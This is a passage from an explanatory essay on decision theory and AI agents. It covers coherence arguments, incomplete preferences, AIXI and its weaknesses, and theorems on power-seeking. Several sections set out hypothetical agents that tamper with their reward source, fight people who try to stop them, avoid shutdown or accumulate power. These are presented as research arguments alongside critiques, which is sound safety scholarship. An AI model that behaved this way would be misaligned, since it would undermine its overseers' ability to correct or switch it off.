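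Shah replies that somebody still has to decide what counts as an outcome, and that this decision comes from intuition, not from the theorem. He doubts that restricting utility to states of the world is enough, unless those states are described coarsely, by features people care about. A detailed enough description of the house would include the scuff marks from every twitch.

Another option is to allow only simple utility functions. A function that lists the correct twitch for every possible history is as long as the policy itself, so it doesn't help predict the robot. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's logic but argues that if it is useful to model a system as an expected-utility maximiser, the system will seem goal-directed. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024) tries to build simplicity into a measure of coherence.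 It compares two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random, while the second picks a reward function at random, with simpler functions more likely, and then takes a policy that is optimal for it. Roughly, a policy is coherent if the second method is much likelier to produce it than the first. The measurement is awkward because one policy may be optimal for many reward functions, and one reward function may have many optimal policies.

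We can also ask what an agent would do in other circumstances. A robot with motors driven by random numbers might look the same for a week as a robot whose goal is to twitch as often as possible. If somebody comes to dismantle them, only the second robot has a reason to resist. Shah's utility function covers every possible history, so it fits either response, and this test counts against his construction only if we also limit what the utility function can depend on. Shah agrees that studying a particular system in this way could show how goal-directed it is, but the argument was supposed to work without any evidence about the system.

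In a review of Shah's essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy takes Yudkowsky to claim only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected-utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it. On this reading, Shah refuted something that Yudkowsky hadn't said. Kosoy agrees with Shah that the model is vacuous without further constraints, and concludes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions are not good enough for studying goal-directed behaviour. Kosoy expects goal-directed AI because protecting the world from dangerous AI would take sophisticated long-term plans, and a system that can produce such plans is goal-directed almost by definition.

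I think Kosoy's reading makes the claim defensible, but it also moves most of the work into the "if".

 

### What would push an AI towards coherence?

Yudkowsky replied to Shah that a preference for running in circles is logically possible, but training would remove it if developers grade an AI on later outcomes, because policies that run in circles would get poor grades. This argument rests on an assumption about how people train AI, not on a theorem. The assumption is reasonable, since developers already reward models for finishing long tasks.

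Shah showed that coherence rules out no behaviour, but it could still make some behaviour much more likely. Katja Grace makes the general case for this in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) and describes three ways it could happen: an agent may have reason to reform its own preferences, its makers may have reason to reform them, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

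She also distinguishes between behaviour that can be interpreted as coherent and an agent that is actually coherent. Suppose an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $1 a week more than it first agreed to, and the user still can't take morning classes. An observer can always say that the program wanted that sequence of choices. But if the program internally favours saving the user's money and just weighs money inconsistently between choices, it has a reason to change.

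Grace expects such changes to be modest. An agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will probably settle on a number like twelve, rather than come to value some intricate sequence of purchases. It still wants much the same things but wastes less effort getting them, so on average it becomes more goal-directed.

She is cautious about how large the effect is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture have not made people coherent, as Allais's gambles show. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise treats the pressure as real but perhaps often too weak to matter.

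The strength presumably depends on the source. Training a model to predict text or actions accurately need not make its choices coherent, even if developers then use the model to pursue a goal. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Douglas, 2025) studies policies that choose each action with the probability the predictor gives it, given that the goal is achieved. In a small example, path A wins 60% of the time, and path B leads to a fork where one turning wins 90% of the time and the other never wins. The predictor has learned from players who choose at random everywhere, so it gives path B only a 45% chance of winning. Given a win, it gives path A a probability of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.225), or about 57%.

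But on path B the policy would always take the good turning, because the other turning never wins. It would win 90% of the time if it always chose path B, but it wins only about 73%. The predictor is already perfectly accurate about the random players, so better prediction wouldn't help. Training that rewarded the policy's own wins would push it towards path B.

*Agency and Coherence* suggests that competing with scheming, coherent rivals would push a model towards coherence more strongly than ordinary training does, though enough training may add up to the same pressure. Suppose the pupils in a classroom stock market trade only to make prices hit numbers they find funny. The market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. If a few pupils start trading for profit, the others will soon run out of money, and prices will begin to look sensible. Whether anything like this happens to AI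 systems depends on whether their incoherence makes them lose something they need to keep operating.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that some theorem proves that agents risk dominated strategies unless they maximise expected utility. He examined the theorems usually cited and found none that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's don't concern losses. The Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. Wald's theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

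That leaves money pumps, which are arguments rather than theorems because they depend on assumptions about how an agent will choose. *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes completeness in all its arguments for the other three axioms, so they don't work if completeness fails.

An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a preference gap, and completeness forbids only the gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gains another dollar. Someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided if the egg comes with a dollar, and this person has a preference gap. An agent with a preference gap still has to do something when it faces the two options, which can make completeness look trivial.

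Call the egg with a dollar A, the egg alone A−, and the album B. The person prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function can represent these preferences. If no preference meant equal utility, A and A− would both have the same utility as B, and therefore as each other, which contradicts the preference for A. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) makes the same argument using pizza toppings.

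Suppose the person owns A and someone offers to swap it for B. The person has no preference between the two, so they may accept. Someone then offers to swap B for A−, and the person may accept again. If they make both swaps, they have given up a dollar for nothing. This can happen even if they knew about both offers from the start.

But their preferences never forced them to do this. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it previously turned down. Under this rule, the person who gave up A refuses A− and keeps the album. This doesn't go against their preferences, because they don't prefer A− to the album.

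The rule never forces an agent to take something it likes less, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent gave up A and now has to choose between C and D. The rule would exclude C if C is worse than A, which would hurt the agent only if D is worse than C. But then both options are worse than A, and an agent that could foresee this would have kept A. If the agent couldn't foresee it, a loss might reflect ignorance rather than a fault in its preferences.

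Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a formal version of the result. Under Petersen's rule, the agent compares whole plans and chooses an acceptable one that is not worse than any plan available earlier. At the start, "swap for the album, then for the egg" is worse than "keep the egg and the dollar", so the agent never makes both swaps. Petersen proves that, under stated conditions, such an agent neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains.

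### Do such agents gain by filling the gaps?

*Why Not Subagents?* offers the most interesting reply, that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often do better by completing them. We can model the agent as a committee of two, each with a veto. One member cares about money and the other about keepsakes. Tomorrow they will get an offer either to sell a keepsake or to buy one, with equal probability. Selling is worth 3 to the member who cares about money and −1 to the other, and buying is worth the reverse. If they wait to decide, one of them will veto whichever offer arrives, and both will get nothing. If they promise today to accept either offer, each can expect ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. A committee that keeps this promise behaves as if it were maximising the sum of its members' utilities.

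Petersen's rule doesn't avoid this, because an agent that compares whole plans would also see that refusing both offers is a bad plan. One critic objects that the rule merely makes the agent fill the gaps in its preferences at the start, when it settles on a plan.

A decent answer is that the gaps can show up across separate decisions even if they make no difference within a single plan. If the collector can choose among the egg, the egg with a dollar and the album, they might take either of the last two but never the plain egg. We could describe that as indifference between the album and the egg with a dollar. That would mean they prefer the album to the plain egg, but they might still take the plain egg when those are the only two options.

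Defenders of completeness also argue that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, someone could build an equally capable agent without them, and that this agent would often be simpler. That may be true, but it doesn't show that training will produce the simpler agent. Designers may also have reasons to want an agent with gaps, since some hope to use them to keep AI correctable.

### What is left of the argument

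The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) examines the whole argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* and concludes that it fails, but in a way that helps show how to model advanced AI. Harris's *Summary* of the paper identifies three claims that would together let us predict an AI's behaviour: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what expected-utility maximisers do.

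Petersen's agent is a counterexample to the claim that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility, and Shah's twitching robot shows how little we can predict from knowing that an agent maximises expected utility. The claim that AI will avoid exploitation is more plausible, but it has limits, because finding and closing a loophole takes computation and an AI gains nothing by closing one that nobody will ever use.

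A narrower prediction still holds. If training or competition rewards an AI for outcomes that depend on a scarce resource, it should use that resource more consistently as it becomes more capable, at least in the situations it often meets. An AI that runs a hospital budget and is rewarded for saving lives should come to spend as if every life had roughly the same price, and its operators would be unwise to count on it making the administrator's mistake with the dialysis machine. The same AI might keep circular preferences about pizza toppings for as long as acting on them doesn't reduce its reward.

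## How would an agent with unlimited computing power behave, and what changes when power is limited?

The axioms of probability do not specify an agent's prior, but in 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every problem. Hutter's AIXI is an agent that uses this prior to make predictions and choose actions. Because AIXI has a definite prior and a definite goal, researchers have proved much more about it than about rational agents in general, and several of their results show weaknesses in it.

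### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's hypotheses are computer programs that print strings of 0s and 1s. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a string is therefore the probability that a computer running random code will print it. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the prior combines Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the data with Occam's preference for simple ones.

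Suppose there were only three programs:

| Output | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 forever | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| 1 and 0 in turn | 5 bits | 1/32 |
| four 1s, then 0 forever | 7 bits | 1/128 |

The weights are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1. All three programs print a 1 first, and only the second program prints a 0 next, so the predictor assigns a probability of 4/21, or 19%, to the second digit being 0. If the second digit is a 1 instead, the second program is ruled out. The other two programs agree until the fifth digit, which the predictor gives a 1/17, or 6%, probability of being 0. If that digit is also a 1, only the first program is left, and the predictor makes no more errors.

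Over the whole infinite sequence, the probabilities the predictor gave to wrong digits add up to about 0.25. The limit on this total depends only on the prior. The product of the probabilities given to the correct digits can't fall below the prior for the true program, 16/21, so the total error can't exceed ln(21/16), or about 0.27. With Solomonoff's full prior, the limit is *K* × ln 2, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, the total error is at most about 693, however long the sequence continues. Solomonoff also proved a similar bound for sequences that involve chance, as *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts.

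The length of a program depends on the programming language. For example, a language could have a one-bit command that prints a particular encyclopedia. But a program of fixed length can translate between any two general-purpose languages, so changing the language adds at most a constant to the bound. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* dismisses the contrived cases as a "philosophical nuisance". The constant can still be large, and according to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a bad enough choice of language makes the bound as large as you like.

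### From prediction to action

AIXI and its environment take turns. At step *t* the agent takes an action *a*ₜ, and the environment returns a percept *e*ₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*ₜ. If the agent will run for *m* steps, AIXI's next action is

*a*ₜ = arg max over *a*ₜ of Σ over *e*ₜ … max over *a*ₘ of Σ over *e*ₘ of { (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ) × Σ over *p* of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) }

where the last sum covers every program *p* that returns the percepts *e*₁ to *e*ₘ when it receives the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ.

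The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's prior, adapted to programs that react to what the agent does. It excludes any program inconsistent with what the agent has already seen, which has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule. The round brackets contain the total reward from now on. The alternating "max" and Σ describe a search through possible futures, much like a chess program's search through possible moves. At each future step, the agent averages over the percepts that might arrive, then assumes it will take the best action available.

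*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average. No other agent earns a higher average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, although AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this weighted average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

### Would such an agent seize its own reward?

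*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would interfere with the source of its reward. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward.

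Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded, so the agent can't tell from its data which one determines the reward. It can easily test this by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so the agent rejects the hypothesis about the box and tries to keep the camera pointed at a 1. If a person sent the rewards instead, the agent might likewise conclude that sending the reward was what pleased the person, and no observation could refute this.

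Holding up a piece of paper is harmless, but the agent wants the camera to see a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, or from people who want to take the paper away, and people need that energy to live.

This conclusion is conditional. The agent must plan far ahead, consider both hypotheses plausible, and find the experiment cheap. It must also be able to beat people who try to stop it, which depends on its situation as well as its reasoning. For AI systems that exist today, a more basic doubt is whether they pursue reward at all. Levine notes that training an agent with rewards often doesn't produce one that seeks reward after deployment. If a system did end up planning for reward, for whatever reason, it would still face the ambiguity that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe. (Other theorems ask whether optimal agents with quite different goals would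 seek power too.)

### Bad priors

The choice of programming language adds only a constant to the bound on a predictor's errors, but Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has no such guarantee.

For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing", there is a language in which a very short program describes a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. Leike and Hutter call the result of choosing such a language a dogmatic prior. For example, the average reward might always be between 0 and 1, and the agent might think it is ten times likelier to be in the punishing world than in a normal one. It can then expect at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from breaking the rule, even if it would get the maximum reward in a normal world. The agent will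 therefore obey as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

The agent also never discovers its mistake. As long as it obeys the dogma, the punishing world produces the same percepts as the normal one, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at ten to one. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and its dogma gets only every third digit right. It will earn an average of 1/3 per digit, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2. It may learn what the next digit will be and still give the wrong answer because it expects to be punished for disobeying. A predictor doesn't have this problem because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

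With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can score almost as low as possible on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. If we change the prior used in the measure, a policy of doing nothing can score almost as high as possible. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, or admissible in Wald's sense, meaning that no other policy dominates it across all environments. But the range of environments is so wide that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy and any rival, there is an environment where the policy earns more reward than the rival. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence that depends on the choice of language.

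Excluding such a perverse language is reasonable, but it requires an account of which languages are natural, and no one has a satisfactory one. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring a short translation into some standard language leaves the problem of choosing that standard. This requirement also might not exclude a dogma as simple as "do nothing", which takes few bits to describe.

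### The danger of exploring enough

The obvious remedy for a bad prior is to make the agent explore more. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that AIXI may stop exploring even with a reasonable prior. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives no reward until some unknown step and a reward of 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth.

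At the start, there is a 1/4 chance that the second action already yields a reward. Trying it once is worth about 0.59 on the agent's scale, compared with 0.5 for never trying. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability it assigns to the action never yielding one rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries it again.

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, it eventually does as well as possible from the situation it has reached. AIXI doesn't meet this standard, but some other Bayesian agents that explore more do, at least on average over time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that meeting this standard is dangerous.

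Roughly, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable world has to keep trying everything. However often an action has failed, some computable world fits all the evidence so far and would give the maximum reward forever after one more try. An agent that stopped trying would miss this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in that world. If an action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of survival is at most 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

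The theorem states that, with probability 1, the agent either is destroyed or loses every real opportunity to be destroyed. For an agent in the physical world, losing every such opportunity would mean losing most of its abilities. The proof assumes that the true environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever, though the result holds for all known asymptotically optimal agents without this assumption. Asymptotic optimality does not protect an agent from destruction, because a destroyed agent counts as optimal if it can do nothing to improve its position.

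An agent that explores too little may never correct a bad prior, while one that explores enough to correct any prior will eventually do something disastrous if disaster is possible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor do the exploring, so the exploration is only as safe as the mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often.

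### What AIXI leaves out

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, which is why none can run AIXI. A computer can approach the prior from below by running more and more programs for longer, but it can't tell how close it has come, because a program that has printed nothing for a year may still print something tomorrow. Hutter's 2000 paper included a limited version, AIXItl, that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. Its computing time per decision grows in proportion to *t* × 2^*l*, so allowing one more bit doubles the work. Approximations with much narrower sets of hypotheses have learned simple games, including a version of Pac-Man. (Some researchers argue that language models also approximate Solomonoff's predictor.)

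AIXI also stands outside the world it models, and more computing power wouldn't change that. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei, the kind of agent AIXI models, is playing a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, he affects it only through the controller, and nothing in it can hurt him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. That world is bigger than she is and can damage her, and she is made of the same material as everything else in it.

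AIXI's hypotheses are all the programs that receive its actions and return percepts. None of them contains AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable. AIXI can learn that certain actions lead to low rewards, but it has no hypothesis in which its own reasoning runs on a computer that a fire could destroy or an engineer could alter. Any real AI system, like Emmy, is part of the world it reasons about, and researchers have tried several ways of adapting the Bayesian ideal to such systems.

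### Logical induction

Bayes' rule describes how to learn from observations but doesn't cover learning by thinking. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, sets a standard that an agent can meet while still unsure of statements it could in principle prove.

A logical inductor sets a price each day for every statement of arithmetic, as if the statement were a share that pays $1 if it is true. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving new theorems. According to Levine, the prices must be set so that no trader that computes in polynomial time (roughly, reasonably fast) and has limited risk can make unlimited profit.

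Suppose a trader notices that every tenth statement on some list turns out to be provable, while the inductor keeps pricing these statements at 50 cents. The trader can buy each one and make 50 cents when it is proved, so its total profit can grow without limit. The inductor must therefore raise its prices for these statements towards $1, even before anyone has proved them.

This resembles a Dutch book argument with a less powerful bookmaker. The prices may be incoherent on any given day, as long as no fast trader can exploit this for unlimited profit. They also change without new observations and needn't follow Bayes' rule. They still have something like the martingale property, because a trader that could foresee a rise with little computation would buy beforehand. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

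### Infra-Bayesianism and ignorance

Solomonoff's bound depends on the prior probability of the true hypothesis, so it gives no guarantee if the truth isn't among the hypotheses. An agent much smaller than its world can't hold a complete description of it. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing around 2020, allows hypotheses to be incomplete. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst case.

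An agent might know only that between 40% and 80% of the balls in an urn are red. For $5 it can buy a ticket that pays $10 if the next ball is red, or one that pays $10 if it isn't. In the worst case, the first ticket loses $1 on average and the second loses $3, so the agent buys neither. A Bayesian would want one of them unless its probability of red was exactly 1/2.

This cautious approach lets the agent use partial knowledge. For example, it can learn that every second digit of a sequence is 0 without a theory of the other digits. Appel and Kosoy proved bounds on regret for decisions of this general kind in 2025. But if the set of distributions is very wide, the worst case may be so bad that the agent refuses almost everything.

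In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter apply a related idea to AIXI. Some of AIXI's programs get stuck and stop producing percepts, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could instead represent ignorance of what comes next.

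The interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the environment stops before giving the reward. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, and values are scaled so that always playing safe is worth 1. If stopping means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If stopping means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst that can follow, which is a reward of 1 at every step because the example has no lower reward. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes it. If 0 were a possible reward, the worst case would be as bad as death, and the agent would play safe under both interpretations.

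Wyeth and Hutter replace rewards with other utility functions partly in response to the argument that AIXI would seize power whatever rewards people gave it. They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that what happens in the very distant future makes little difference. Otherwise, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent that earns 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t* always does better by waiting one more step. The worst-case version is somewhat easier to approximate than the general one, but they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify such pessimism.

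### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI considers only computable hypotheses but is not itself computable, so an AIXI that met another AIXI would not have the other agent among its hypotheses. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each hypothesis their agents consider is a whole universe that includes the agent itself, so an agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

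A reflective oracle allows these universes to contain other agents of the same kind. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. If every definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. With the oracle, each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, and the agents can predict one another consistently.

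Self-prediction also changes how the agents choose. Suppose two copies of an agent must each cooperate or refuse. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Refusing gets an agent more whatever its copy does, so it is the rational choice in classical game theory. But an agent that predicts itself treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, so it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from refusing, and it cooperates. The same kind of calculation leads to taking one box in the Newcomb problem. Decision theorists who would take both boxes will object that neither copy's choice causes the other's.

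The agents needn't be exact copies. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a Solomonoff prior gives it more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given enough time, the agents settle into an approximate equilibrium in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs. These agents are still ideal because they weigh every computable universe.

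### The best program for a given computer

In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took a different approach, starting from the computer the agent has to run on. They call a program bounded optimal for a given machine and class of environments if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected utility. The time a program spends computing affects its utility, because the environment can change before the program finishes.

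Suppose in the urn game, a seller gives the agent one second to decide whether to buy the $6 ticket, but the agent's machine needs two seconds to calculate a posterior. A program that applies Bayes' rule never answers in time, so it earns nothing. The program "buy after red" still earns 40 cents a round, but a designer or a training process had to find that program beforehand.

On this view, Bayes' rule is one method that a good program might use, and whether it should depends on the machine and the task. In the urn game, calculating the posterior would do better than the fixed rule if the agent's machine were three times as fast and the seller changed the price every round. This dependence makes general predictions difficult. We can calculate an ideal Bayesian's choices from its prior and utility function, but to identify a bounded-optimal program we also need to know the machine's speed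 and memory and the situations it will face. Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine.

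## Do optimal agents seek power, and does this carry over to trained systems?

In 2008 Steve Omohundro suggested that we can predict some of what an ideal agent will do without knowing its goal, because some means are useful for so many ends that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in 2012, and researchers call it instrumental convergence. For example, one AI might want to make paperclips, another to turn a webcam's pixels blue, and a third to make people look happy. All three will get more of what they want if they stay switched on, gain computing power and stop anyone from changing their goals.

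Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that most of the suggested means are forms of power. Survival, for example, leaves an agent with at least some power to pursue its goals. This matters for safety because people will most want to switch off an AI when its goal turns out to be wrong, and almost any wrong goal would give it a reason to resist.

### A dead end and a fork

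The informal argument doesn't define "most goals". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the phrase precisely and proves a theorem about it. The paper uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states, always knows which one it is in, and receives a reward that depends on the state.

Suppose an agent has two possible moves. The first leads to a dead end, where the agent stays forever. The second leads to a fork, where it can choose among three other end states. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so only its end state matters. If we draw the rewards of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. Three of them lie beyond the fork, so the second move is optimal with probability 3/4. With 99 end states beyond the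 fork, that probability rises to 99%. If the dead end represents shutdown, an optimal agent with a random reward function will therefore usually avoid it.

The result depends on how much the agent cares about future reward. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the reward at the dead end with the reward at the fork itself, and the two are equally likely to be higher. In a similar game in Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the chance that waiting is optimal rises from 1/2 to 2/3 as the agent cares more about the future.

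Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent collects from *s* onward if it follows the best policy. A reward *t* steps away counts γ^*t* times as much as an immediate one, where γ is between 0 and 1. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward the agent gets for starting in *s*, which it can't influence. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

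If each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent must accept whatever reward it finds. The fork has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three draws.

### Swapping the rewards

The theorem starts from any reward function and considers every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. It therefore doesn't require goals to assign independent random rewards to every state, which real goals don't do. Suppose the four end states have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign these numbers, the 10 goes to a state beyond the fork. For any four different numbers, the largest also goes beyond the fork in 18 of the 24 assignments. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour a move, they mean that, whichever reward function we start from, at least as many of these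 reassignments favour that move as favour the alternative.

In larger environments, the proof needs a symmetry. The futures available after one move must contain a copy of the futures available after the other. This means we can make the smaller set of futures match part of the larger set by swapping the labels of some pairs of states. In the example, we can swap the dead end with any of the other three end states. Exchanging the rewards of those two states turns any reward function that favours the dead end into one that favours the fork. No two reward functions turn into the same one, so those that favour the dead end can never be a majority. The theorem also requires that the agent can't reach these states by a third route.

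For agents that maximise their long-run average reward, the symmetry is easier to find. In Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other endings. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though few resemble the game's own score.

But more power isn't always better. Suppose one road leads to a junction with two end states. A second road leads to a third end state and also to the same junction, but reaches the junction one step later. The second road offers more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is the best choice only if the third end state has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time. So it isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek power.

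Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but don't prove it. They also warn that trained policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks involve hidden information.

### Would the systems people build have such goals?

The theorem is based on counting reward functions, but people don't choose them at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can therefore learn little from it about the agents we should expect. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. A means can be useful for most goals even if few agents would go to extremes to get it. The argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity depends on agents being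 willing to go to such extremes.

An agent can also keep its options open without harming anyone. Having more power in Turner's sense makes an agent better able to achieve its goals, but those goals might be harmless, such as saving the whales. Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad also objects to counting reassigned rewards. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. If we swapped the two numbers, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, far more of the possible swaps would make him a criminal, but he would be no more likely to become one. His genes and upbringing didn't give him his values by shuffling numbers among outcomes, and training doesn't give an AI its values that way either.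 Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that theorems which assume almost nothing about an AI's designers can show at most that the designers should use some judgment.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suggest that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but we can't learn from the theorem how hard it is.

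In another objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. If real agents behaved this way, we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see all these states as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

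The second answer is more plausible, but it raises the problem Shah found with utility functions, that someone has to decide which differences between states matter. An AI that wants to finish a piece of work still has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't do the work while it is switched off or counting sheep in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. This is Omohundro's original argument, and it depends on what the AI wants rather than on how many reward functions favour each move.

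### Agents that are not optimal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove similar results without assuming the agent is optimal. They require only that its decision procedure be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose a program playing Pac-Man can end up dead, with an apple or with a cherry, and it assigns these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0, so it chooses death. If we swap the utility of death with that of either fruit, it survives. Each setting that leads to death therefore has two counterparts that lead to survival. The same argument works for many procedures that don't reliably pick the best outcome, but not for one that chooses death whatever its settings are.

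For the settings to produce a tendency to survive, they must also redirect the program among long-term outcomes, which requires some ability. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first actions. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down a ladder. Under most reward functions, a program that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will choose one of the four other actions and die. Turner and Tadepalli explain that DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the game's first room, so no reward they consider can send it to another. A better explorer such as Go-Explore could go to different rooms depending on which items carried rewards. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better training methods to be more retargetable, and trained agents to begin seeking power once the methods are good enough.

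This result is still about most settings, so it doesn't answer Thorstad's point that developers choose the settings. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to take training into account. They assume that a trained agent has learned some goal consistent with the rewards it received. Many goals usually are, because the rewards cover only situations that came up in training. If the agent faces a new choice between shutdown and carrying on, the swapping argument applies to the states whose rewards training didn't determine. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

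This partly answers the objection about designers, who control the rewards in training but not how the system generalises from them. But a real system may generalise predictably, whereas the proof treats its goal more like a random draw from the goals that fit the training rewards. Thorstad also notes that the result concerns avoiding shutdown, which is not the same as seeking power over people.

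### Rewards and learned goals

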